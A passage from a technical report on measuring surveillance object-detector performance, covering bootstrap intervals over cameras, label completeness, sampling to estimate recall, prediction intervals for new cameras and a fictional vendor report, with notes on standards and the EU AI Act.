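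2. Draw ten cameras at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep every frame of each camera drawn, and give repeated frames new image numbers so that the program counts them each time.
3. Pool the frames and calculate mAP on the whole pool.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the mAP values is the "percentile" interval.

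Averaging a separate mAP for each camera in the third step would give a different measure, because AP depends on how detections from different cameras rank against each other. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) likewise resamples whole surveillance videos 10,000 times and recalculates its measure on the pooled frames each time. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which resamples 704 videos, describes 10,000 draws as more than enough and 2,000 as defensible. For a test on a single camera, the evaluator can draw days or separate clips instead of cameras.

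The width of the interval depends heavily on whether frames or cameras are resampled. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% on each of nine cameras and 30% on a tenth, with 500 people on each, so overall recall is 84%. Resampling single frames gives an interval of about 83% to 85%. Resampling cameras gives 72% to 90%, because the tenth camera is absent from about 35% of the draws, where recall is 90%, and appears three or more times in 7% of them, where recall is 72% or lower.

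Even the wider interval can miss the true recall, because a bootstrap can't account for a type of camera that isn't in the sample. If one in ten cameras across a large network is this bad, a team that picks ten at random has a 35% chance of getting none of them. Every bootstrap resample then has a recall of 90%, so the interval runs from 90% to 90%, although the network's true recall is 84%.

mAP has a similar problem with rare classes. If mopeds appear on only one of the ten cameras, 35% of the draws contain no mopeds. The COCO program leaves the class out of those averages, so the interval mixes mAP values for different lists of classes. Grouping the cameras by type and drawing within each group can help when several cameras show the class. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) does something similar with images, resampling normal and anomalous ones separately. With only one moped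 camera, the best option is to report its AP separately and say that it comes from one camera.

The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, such as the effect of the random seed in *Roboflow100-VL*, because every draw uses the same trained detector.

Chance can also change which detector scores highest. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022) repeatedly drew samples equal to 30% of COCO's validation images, found that the mAP ranges of different detectors overlapped, and concluded that their ranking could flip by chance. The overlap can make this risk look larger than it is, because a sample of hard images tends to lower every detector's score. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should calculate both mAPs on each sample and report the range of the differences between them.

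### How often the intervals are right

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The share it actually achieves is called its coverage. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on 24 medical tasks with 19 models each. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew artificial test sets of various sizes (10,000 per size for most measures), computed an interval from each set and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

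The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable method overall. The BCa bootstrap, the default in the Python library SciPy, did well for averages but failed badly for medians. Measures that average over classes needed larger samples. With roughly 50 cases, confidence intervals for ordinary accuracy contained the true value about 94% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, needed about three times as many cases to do the same. Most of the serious failures occurred on datasets where some classes were rare.

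When André and colleagues averaged average precision (AP) over classes, the coverage of both the percentile and BCa intervals improved unusually slowly as the samples grew. The "basic" bootstrap did better here, although it was usually the worst of the three. They suspect a known upward bias in AP but can't fully explain the result. They tested classifiers and segmentation models, not detectors, but detection mAP is also an AP averaged over classes, so a percentile interval from a small test set probably misses the true value more than 5% of the time.

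They also assumed independent images and warn that ignoring groups generally makes intervals too narrow. Simulations in other fields show how large this effect can be. In one set of scenarios in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025), intervals that ignored the groups covered the true value 61% to 65% of the time, while intervals that accounted for the groups and for how few there were covered it 94% of the time. In *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026), accounting for groups raised coverage from about 71% to 86%, still well short of 95%.

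Ten cameras is a very small number of groups. Even with 40 groups, intervals from a bootstrap method in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) had only 90.6% to 93.5% coverage. Scaling the intervals with Student's t distribution, a standard correction for small samples, raised coverage to between 93.8% and 95.2%. In the example with ten cameras and a detection rate of 80%, the same kind of correction would widen the margin of error from 7.9 to about 9.1 points.

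### When the labels are incomplete

These intervals also assume that the annotators were right. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested this assumption by relabelling images from four well-known datasets. Three annotators in turn placed a point on every object they could see, including doubtful ones. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then voted on its class.

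To estimate how many objects were still missing, experts checked 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes).

| Dataset | Objects, original | Objects, new | Increase | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
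| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Many of the added objects don't correct a mistake by the original annotators. KITTI marks some areas as "don't care", and the new annotators labelled the objects in them. COCO sometimes puts one box around a group, and the new annotators labelled its members. This may be why COCO's count rose by 40% although the experts found only 13.1% of objects missing. Reducing the missing share from 13.1% to 6.1% would by itself raise the count by only about 8%.

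Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels, keeping only the new labels on which at least 80% of the votes agreed. The table shows mAP:

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
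| YOLO-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The paper describes the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO but not for KITTI. On COCO, scores fell by up to 5.2 points and two pairs of neighbouring detectors swapped places. On KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first. RT-DETR-L, YOLOv8-L and Faster R-CNN, which had been trained on KITTI's original labels, lost 39 to 51 points, while the three open-vocabulary detectors gained.

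The trained detectors probably scored lower because they had learned KITTI's rules about what to label. Boxes on distant cars would not have helped their scores under the old labels, but leaving them out counts as a miss under the new ones. The extra objects can't easily explain the whole drop. A detector that found every old object and none of the new ones would keep about 62% of its recall (1/1.6), whereas RT-DETR-L kept only 35% of its mAP. The number of labelled objects may have grown much more in some classes, and mAP gives every class equal weight. The new boxes also differ in position, and the paper classes 18.1% of the original KITTI boxes as misaligned.

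### Comparing mAP across labelling rules

Changing the labels on KITTI lowered RT-DETR-L's mAP by 51 points, even though the images and detections stayed the same. A detector that scores 50 on one dataset and 30 on another may therefore find objects equally well in both. Label differences could explain some of the 61% loss that Chakraborty and colleagues measured between datasets.

A fair comparison uses the same rule for which objects count in both datasets. The team can write down that rule, relabel a few hundred random images from each dataset and compare the detector's results on those. It takes less work to score only objects that both groups of annotators were likely to label, such as people above a certain height, and ignore detections on smaller ones. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of the votes agreed, the objects missing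 from the original labels fell from 44.1% to 7.3% of the original count on COCO, and from 57.4% to 2.4% on KITTI.

Annotators can also agree that an object is present but draw different boxes. Dumitriu and colleagues had two experts each relabel 200 frames of rip currents that the other had annotated, without seeing the earlier labels. Between 95% and 98% of the matched objects had an IoU above 0.5, but only 52% to 68% exceeded 0.75, depending on the type of outline. At COCO's stricter thresholds, one expert's outlines would often count as errors when graded against the other's. Rip currents have no sharp edge, so experts should agree much better on people and cars. For an alarm that only has to detect a person, a threshold of 0.5 avoids most of this disagreement.

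### Labelling a sample of the new feed

Suppose an operator has 100,000 frames from a new camera. At the operating threshold, the detector draws a box in 2,000 of them and nothing in the other 98,000. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each frame contains at most one person and at most one box, and that frames with a false box contain nobody.

The operator divides the frames into these two groups and labels a random sample from each:

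| Group | Frames | Labelled | Result | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a detection | 2,000 | 200 | 160 correct | 1,600 correct |
| Without a detection | 98,000 | 980 | 4 with a missed person | 400 with a missed person |

Precision is 160/200, or 0.80. Recall is 1,600/(1,600 + 400), also 0.80. Recall has to be weighted because each labelled frame represents ten frames in the first group and 100 in the second. Counting the labelled frames without weights would give a recall of 160/164, or 0.98.

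The precision estimate is more reliable than the recall estimate. Precision has a Wilson interval of 0.74 to 0.85, and André and colleagues found this type of interval accurate for proportions even in very small samples. The recall estimate depends mostly on four missed people. For a count of four, the exact 95% Poisson interval is 1.09 to 10.24 expected misses. Each miss in the sample represents 100 frames, so between 109 and 1,024 frames could contain a missed person, and recall could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.94. This range assumes that the number of correct detections is fixed at 1,600. If precision were also at the bottom of its range, recall could be as low as about 0.59.

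Recall is the costly quantity because misses are hidden among a huge number of frames with nothing in them. The annotator looks at 245 frames for each miss, and only the number of misses makes the estimate more precise. If misses keep turning up at the same rate, the range narrows slowly:

| Frames without detections labelled | Misses found | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 4 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
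| 3,920 | 16 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 9,800 | 40 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

To estimate recall with about the same margin of error as precision, the operator has to label 9,800 of these frames, compared with 200 for precision. In the re-annotation study, one annotator took an average of 3.47 seconds to check a KITTI image for one class and mark what was there. At that speed, 980 frames would take about an hour, 9,800 more than nine hours, and all 98,000 about 94 hours. Dark or crowded frames could take longer.

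Dividing the frames into groups is still much better than picking 1,180 at random from the whole feed. A random sample of that size would contain only about five frames with a missed person and about 24 with a detection, and 24 is too few for a useful estimate of precision.

The operator can also group frames where misses are more likely, such as night frames or frames with a box just below the operating threshold, and label a larger share of them. Every other group still needs some labels, because the detector may draw no box around a person at an unlit fence. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing such groups with someone who knows the application.

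Their procedure also starts with a minimum acceptable score and ends with a capability index:

$$C_{pl} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{minimum}}{\text{estimate} - \text{lower end of the interval}}$$

If the operator requires a recall of 0.70, the index for the sample of 980 frames is (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.80 − 0.61), or about 0.53. Albertini and colleagues classify any value below 1 as unacceptable. With 9,800 frames and the same estimated recall, the index would be about 1.9. So a low index can result from a small sample rather than a bad detector. An index above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the required recall, which readers can already see from the interval.

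All of these ranges are calculated as if the labelled frames were independent. If the four misses all show one person who sat by the fence for an hour, they are evidence about only one visit. Spreading the sample over many days reduces this problem, and the operator should report the number of separate visits as well as the number of frames.

Annotators' mistakes also affect the result. If they overlook half of the people the detector missed, the true number of frames with a miss is 800 and recall is 0.67. They may also accept suggestions too readily. Penquitt and colleagues compared votes on an object's class with and without a proposed answer. Proposing an answer raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects but had no such effect on KITTI. Annotators should therefore label the frames without seeing the detector's boxes, and software can match their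 labels to the boxes afterwards.

### No misses and the rule of three

Sometimes the annotator finds no misses at all. A bootstrap is useless in this case, because every new draw also contains no misses and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The rule of three gives a more honest limit. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

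$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no miss in 300 cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The implication for recall depends on what counts as a case. If 300 different people walk past and the detector finds all of them, recall is probably above 99%. If an annotator checks 300 frames without detections and finds nobody, up to 1% of all frames without detections could still contain a missed person. On the feed above, that is 980 of 98,000 frames, so recall could be as low as 1,600/2,580, or 0.62. To show that recall is at least 0.95, the annotator would have to check about 3,500 of these frames and find no misses.

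Testing with people who walk past on purpose therefore takes less work than testing with empty frames, although, as with replica guns in a school, the result applies only to the conditions tested. A clip of 300 frames showing one person walking past counts as one case.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled frames

The other 97,020 frames without detections can still improve the estimate if a second model is run on them, such as a larger detector that is too slow for live video. An estimate made without labels would rely on the second model's outputs being correct, but prediction-powered inference uses the labelled frames to correct for its errors.

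Let $Z$ be 1 if the annotator finds a missed person in a frame and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the second model's answer to the same question. With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled frames, the estimated share of frames with a miss, in the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{unlabelled} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{labelled}\left(Z - \lambda g\right)$$

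The first part is the second model's estimate, and the second part corrects that model's average error. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the combined estimate relies on the model, and when $\lambda$ is zero it uses only the human labels.

Suppose the second model reports a person in 582 of the unlabelled frames, or 0.60%. In the 980 labelled frames, it reports the four people the annotator found and one false positive. With $\lambda$ at 1, the correction is (4 − 5)/980, or −0.10%, so the estimate is 0.50%. That is 490 frames with a missed person, so recall is 1,600/2,090, or about 0.77.

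The standard error falls by about half because the second model and the annotator rarely disagree. They differ on one frame, while the estimate from labels alone depends on four misses. Labels alone would need about four times as many frames to reach the same standard error. But the gain is very uncertain because it is calculated from a single disagreement. If the second model had missed one of the four people and raised three false alarms, there would have been four disagreements and no gain at $\lambda = 1$.

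For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the second model is biased, provided the labelled and unlabelled frames are random samples of the same feed. Labels from June therefore can't correct the model's errors in December. If the second model also misses people at the fence, the labelled frames still account for them, but no better than they would without the model. The formula estimates an average over frames, so it suits miss rates and counts of people but not mAP, which isn't such an average.

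*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) estimates performance from the scores of several classifiers at once. Its method, SSME, fits a statistical model of how the scores are distributed for each true class, then uses it to infer the probable labels of the unlabelled examples. With 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its errors in estimating performance were 5.1 times smaller than those from labels alone.

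SSME was tested on medical records, text and molecules, but not on detectors. An operator could try it by turning detection into a yes-or-no question for each frame, such as whether a person is present. The main danger is a mistake that all the models share. If none of them responds to people at the fence, SSME will probably infer that most of those frames are empty, and a small labelled sample may contain too few of those frames to correct the error.

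## How to report performance when the deployment feed is unknown

A company that sells a detector to many sites can't label video from cameras its customers haven't installed yet. It can only test the detector on other cameras and publish enough detail for a buyer to judge whether the results apply. The buyer needs to know how much the results vary between cameras as well as their average.

### The range to expect at the next camera

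Suppose a vendor tests a person detector on eight cameras that supplied no training images. Its recall, the share of people it finds, is 0.89, 0.87, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.58 on each camera respectively. The mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.10.

The usual 95% confidence interval describes the mean. With $k$ cameras, a mean of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$, it is

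$$\bar r \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.78 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{8}}$$

or about 0.70 to 0.86. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is larger for small samples. This interval suits a company that will install hundreds of similar cameras and cares about their average. A buyer with one camera needs a wider range, because that camera could be much better or worse than average:

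$$\bar r \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} = 0.78 \pm 2.36 \times 0.10 \times 1.06$$

This gives 0.53 to 1.03, and since recall can't exceed 1, the range is about 0.53 to 1.

Statisticians call this a prediction interval, and medical researchers use it when they combine studies from different places. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines it as an interval that contains the true effect in a new study 95% of the time, provided the new study takes place in similar conditions.

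Testing more cameras narrows the two ranges very differently. The table assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Cameras tested | 95% interval for the mean | Range for the next camera |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 to 0.94 | 0.42 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.98 |

With 100 cameras, the vendor knows the mean almost exactly, but the score on the buyer's camera could still be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.98 because cameras differ. A small test at the buyer's site is more informative. If 100 people walk past the buyer's camera on separate occasions and the detector finds 78 of them, the 95% interval for recall there is 0.69 to 0.85.

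The calculation for the next camera assumes that recall is roughly normally distributed across cameras. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that this assumption always matters for such ranges, and an upper end of 1.03 shows that it doesn't quite hold here. One remedy is to convert each recall $r$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, calculate the range on that scale and convert it back. That gives 0.48 to 0.94 for these eight cameras.

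The multiplier is also debatable. The formula in the medical literature uses a slightly larger one, which would lower the bottom of the first range from 0.53 to 0.52. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls that choice an ad hoc modification. The second decimal place therefore means little, and "roughly a half to nearly all" is a fair summary for a buyer.

A vendor can also avoid assuming a normal distribution. If the eight cameras and the next one are random draws from the same population, each of the nine is equally likely to have the lowest recall. The next camera's recall then has a one in nine chance (11%) of falling below 0.58 and a seven in nine chance (78%) of falling between 0.58 and 0.89. To be 95% sure that the next camera will be no worse than the worst one tested, the vendor would need to test 19 cameras.

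All of these ranges hold only if the next camera resembles the eight test cameras. Vendors seldom pick test cameras at random. They are more likely to use cooperative customers' sites, where someone has mounted the camera well and keeps the lens clean. If the buyer's camera has a fisheye lens on a warehouse ceiling and the eight are all on outdoor walls, the test results don't support any range, and recall could be anything from 0 to 1.

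The vendor can still publish the detector's results at each of the eight cameras, along with each camera's height, angle and lighting. Failures at these cameras are useful warnings even to a buyer with a very different site. If the detector missed most people in unlit areas, a buyer with an unlit fence should expect similar misses. Good results are less reassuring because they may have depended on conditions the new site lacks. The vendor can also state that nobody should rely on the detector at a very different site before testing it there.

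### Naming the worst camera

A mean of 0.78 can come from eight cameras that all score close to 0.78, or from seven that score well and one that barely works. Reporting the worst camera's score distinguishes these cases. In the study of bat caves in Alsini, where most errors occurred at sites with unusual camera positions, the detector's F1 was 0.38 at the worst site. A buyer with a similar camera position would learn more from that figure than from the average over all sites.

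The worst result depends on how many cameras the vendor tested. If recall is normally distributed across cameras with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the worst of three cameras will average about 0.70, the worst of eight about 0.64 and the worst of 30 about 0.58. A vendor who tests 30 cameras would therefore look worse than a less careful one who tests three, even with the same detector, so vendors have to report the number of cameras beside the worst result.

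Chance also makes the worst camera look worse than it is. If each of eight cameras saw 200 people and had a true recall of 0.78, the worst measured recall would still be about 0.74. A recall of 0.58 is too far below that for chance to explain, so something about that camera or its scene must differ. The vendor should describe the difference so that buyers can tell whether their site has the same problem.

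### A fictional report in full

Suppose the vendor sells a detector called Postern 2, which alerts a guard when a person enters a yard, car park or building. The only performance claim in its advertisement is "mAP50 = 0.91". The vendor could instead publish the following report. All figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Postern 2, version 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Alert a guard, who checks the image before acting |
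| Settings | Five frames per second; alarm at a person score of 0.40 or more; the vendor fixed this threshold on other cameras before the test |
| Test on familiar cameras | mAP50 0.91, mAP 0.63; 2,000 images picked at random from the vendor's own dataset; pycocotools |
| Test on held-out cameras | mAP50 0.74 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.81, resampling cameras), mAP 0.46; eight cameras; same program |
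| Labelling rules, both tests | Box around the visible part; people at least 40 pixels high; no posters or reflections |
| AP50 by class, held-out cameras | Person 0.79, car 0.90, van 0.81, bicycle 0.62, motorbike 0.58 (only 41 motorbikes, on two cameras) |
| Recall for people | 0.78 over 1,600 visits; 95% interval for the mean 0.70 to 0.86; about 0.53 to 1 for a similar new camera |
| False alarms | 874 in 2,688 camera-hours, or 0.33 per camera-hour; 95% interval for the mean 0.01 to 0.64 |
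| Recall by condition | Daylight 870 of 1,000 visits (0.87); night with lamps 312 of 400 (0.78); night without lamps 66 of 200 (0.33), on three cameras |
| Worst results | Recall 0.58 at the unlit fence; 1.20 false alarms per hour at the storage yard, mostly from loose tarpaulins |
| Unknown objects, 40 staged passes each | Person alarms: mannequin 37, tarpaulin 9, large dog 6, shopping trolley 0 (true rate could be up to 7%). A ladder lying on the ground causes no alarm, because the detector has no class for it |
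| Conditions tested | One country, March to June; colour cameras 2.5 to 6 metres high; dry weather and rain |
| Not tested | Snow, fog, fisheye or thermal cameras, crowds, wheelchair users, people crawling |
| Test again if | Someone moves or replaces the camera, or changes its settings, the lighting, the detector or the threshold; alarms double or halve for a week; a guard finds a missed person; six months pass |

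A "visit" is one person's passage through the view, from entering to leaving. The detector finds the person if it raises an alarm within three seconds. Boxes in the same place within one minute count as one alarm. The vendor adds the results for each camera:

| Camera | People found, of 200 visits | Recall | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 178 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Loading dock | 174 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
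| Car park with lamps | 168 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Office entrance | 162 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Street corner | 158 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse aisle | 148 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Storage yard | 144 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Unlit fence | 116 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

A buyer can use the full report to estimate the guards' workload and the recall at a particular site, which may be lower than the 91% the advertisement for Postern 2 suggests. Ten cameras with the average false-alarm rate would produce 10 × 24 × 0.33, or about 79 false alarms a day. A single camera like the one in the storage yard would produce 29. If half of the people at a site come in daylight and the other half cross an unlit area at night, the expected recall is 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.60.

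Both mAP50 values come from the same program and labelling rules, so a difference in program or rules can't explain the fall from 0.91 to 0.74. The remaining explanations are the change of cameras and any difference in how hard the scenes are. Alsini recommends that every study report, as a standard, a result on held-out cameras beside the one on familiar data. The labelling rules need their own line because a change of rules alone lowered one detector's mAP by 51 points on KITTI.

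Reporting AP for each class prevents good results on cars from hiding poor results on people, and reporting the count of 41 motorbikes shows how little evidence supports the figure of 0.58. Recall and false alarms depend on the threshold, so the vendor has to state the threshold and fix it before the test. If the vendor picked the best threshold for each of the eight cameras after the test, a buyer without labels couldn't do the same at a new site.

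False alarms per camera-hour are more useful here than precision, because precision would be lower at a quiet camera even if the guard handled the same number of false alarms.

Without the line on conditions that the vendor didn't test, a buyer may assume that the detector works in snow because nobody reported a problem. The staged objects show how the detector handles things outside its class list, and in this case they show that it would be unsuitable for a clothing shop full of mannequins.

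Medical researchers have made the strongest case for the last line, on new tests. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that testing a clinical model on outside data neither guarantees that it will work elsewhere nor shows that it is useful. They propose testing a model's reliability at each site before every deployment, then checking it regularly for as long as it is in use. Their argument also applies to Postern 2, because footage from its eight cameras is outside data for the buyer. A buyer can use the published results to decide which detectors to try, but should test a detector locally before deciding to rely on it.

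The triggers include a sudden fall in alarms because a detector that has stopped working may raise few or none. Users quickly notice extra false alarms, but they can mistake a drop in alarms for an improvement. The fixed six-month interval covers changes that nobody notices, such as a hedge that slowly grows into view.

### Existing guidance

The most detailed advice on choosing measures comes from biomedical imaging. For *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had more than 70 experts vote in several rounds on which measures suit which problems. Users first describe their problem in a structured list, including how small the objects are, how reliable the labels are and whether some errors matter more than others. For object detection, they then decide how closely a box must fit an object, how to match boxes to objects and which scores to calculate.

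When confidence scores are available, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend reporting two measures for each class, one at the operating threshold, such as an F score, and one that covers many thresholds. They reject judging a detector at a single threshold alone. For the second measure, they suggest AP if the user wants a standard figure and the free-response ROC (FROC) score if easy interpretation matters more. An FROC curve plots recall against the average number of false positives per image, so Postern 2's recall of 0.78 at 0.33 false alarms per camera-hour is the video equivalent of one point on it. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend confidence intervals for all measures and warn against ignoring groups in the data, such as images from the same hospital.

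This advice rests on agreement among experts. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists to prove that one set of measures is better than another. Their framework also covers only the choice of measures, not the choice of test sites, so a vendor could follow every step on a random split of its own images and still report nothing about how its detector performs on new cameras.

The table above fits naturally in a model card, a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses, its test data and its results for different groups or conditions. But developers fill in the card themselves, and one that gives a single mAP value and names the training set can look complete to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

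Engineers who work on self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, which may include road types, speeds, weather and light. Aviation uses the same idea for systems that rely on machine learning. For Postern 2, the domain could be "fixed colour cameras, 2.5 to 6 metres high, in daylight or under lamps". Recall inside that domain is (870 + 312)/1,400, or 0.84, compared with 0.78 overall.

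The higher figure is misleading unless the buyer can use the detector only within the domain. For example, someone has to notice when a lamp fails and send a guard to the fence until the lamp works again. A vendor can also improve its reported results by defining the domain more narrowly, so the report should still include results from outside it.

On 18 February 2026, IEC published IEC 62676-6, a standard for software that analyses surveillance video in real time. It covers test methods, performance evaluation and grading rules (IEC, 2026). A common test would make products easier to compare. But a grade can't replace results for each camera and condition, because two products with the same grade could fail in different situations.

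### The EU AI Act

European law will require some vendors to publish part of this information. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and information about the training and test data. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and its metrics, and requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

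Reporting only "mAP50 = 0.91" would probably not be enough under these rules. The vendor of Postern 2 knows that recall falls to 0.33 in unlit areas, so darkness is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. But neither article names a metric, sets a minimum score, or requires held-out cameras or confidence intervals, so a vendor could list "poor lighting" as a limitation without giving a figure.

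The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a law amending the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under listed EU laws, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

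These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although Legal 500 notes special treatment for systems that public authorities use. Whether a detector counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. An ordinary visitor counter in a shop doesn't obviously belong to any of the areas in the table, so many buyers will have to ask for this information in their contracts.

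The standards that could fill in the details are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so vendors have no complete set of official standards to follow.

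### One number or a profile

People who want a single headline number have practical reasons. A buyer may have to compare 20 products, and ranking them is hard when each has a 15-line table. A profile also gives vendors more figures to choose from when they advertise. One could truthfully cite its recall in daylight and another its false alarms in a lobby. A number that everyone calculates the same way leaves less room for this.

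Full profiles take a lot of work, too. At a quiet camera where 20 people pass each day, 200 visits take ten days of video, and someone has to watch it to find the people the detector missed. Splitting the results into small groups also makes the recall measured for each group less certain. If the vendor divided the 1,600 visits evenly among eight cameras and three lighting conditions, each of the 24 groups would contain about 67. Even if the true recall were 0.78 in every group, the lowest measured recall would be about 0.68 by chance, and a buyer could reject the detector for a weakness it doesn't have.

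The main cost of a single number is that it has to settle how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the answer differs between sites. Suppose a rival detector finds 85% of people, compared with 78% for Postern 2, but raises 1.5 false alarms an hour. At a camera that 20 people pass each day, the daily errors are:

| | Missed people | False alarms | Total cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | Total cost if a miss counts as 50 |
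|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postern 2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 52 | 228 |
| Rival | 3.0 | 36 | 66 | 186 |

Postern 2 is the better choice until a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and beyond that the rival is better. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend a score that weights errors by how bad they are, called Expected Cost, for classification problems in which some errors are worse than others. A buyer can calculate such a score from the profile, but a vendor can't calculate it for every buyer in advance.

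A single number can also depend heavily on a choice that readers don't see, such as which interval was used to calculate it. Albertini and colleagues use a capability index, and call a value above 2 excellent and one below 1 unacceptable. The four AI practitioners they interviewed found the approach suitable. Suppose the required recall is at least 0.60. For a company with hundreds of similar cameras, the relevant interval is the confidence interval for the mean of the eight cameras, and the index is (0.78 − 0.60)/(0.78 − 0.70), or about 2.2, which is excellent. For a buyer with one camera, the relevant interval is the range for the next camera, and the same test gives an index of (0.78 − 0.60)/(0.78 − 0.53), or 0.72, which is unacceptable.

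High image accuracy can mislead, because whether a classifier is good enough depends on how people use it. In one wildlife-camera study that Alsini reviewed, classifiers for three desert species were right on 82% to 96% of images. When they ran without human review, their false-positive rates were between 10% and 88%, and the resulting estimates of how widely the animals occurred were off by between −33% and +166%. When the software only removed empty images and people identified the animals, the results matched those of two human reviewers and took 97.7% less labour.

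A buyer can combine the two approaches by setting minimum requirements first. For example, the buyer could require a recall of at least 0.70 in every lighting condition at the site and no more than one false alarm per camera-hour, and then rank the remaining products by price or by Expected Cost. Deshmukh and colleagues similarly define successful transfer to new conditions as making as few errors as possible on the new images while keeping the detector's calibration, its ability to tell classes apart and the share of objects covered by its proposals within set limits.

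Postern 2 would fail the first requirement at any site with an unlit fence and pass both in a lobby.
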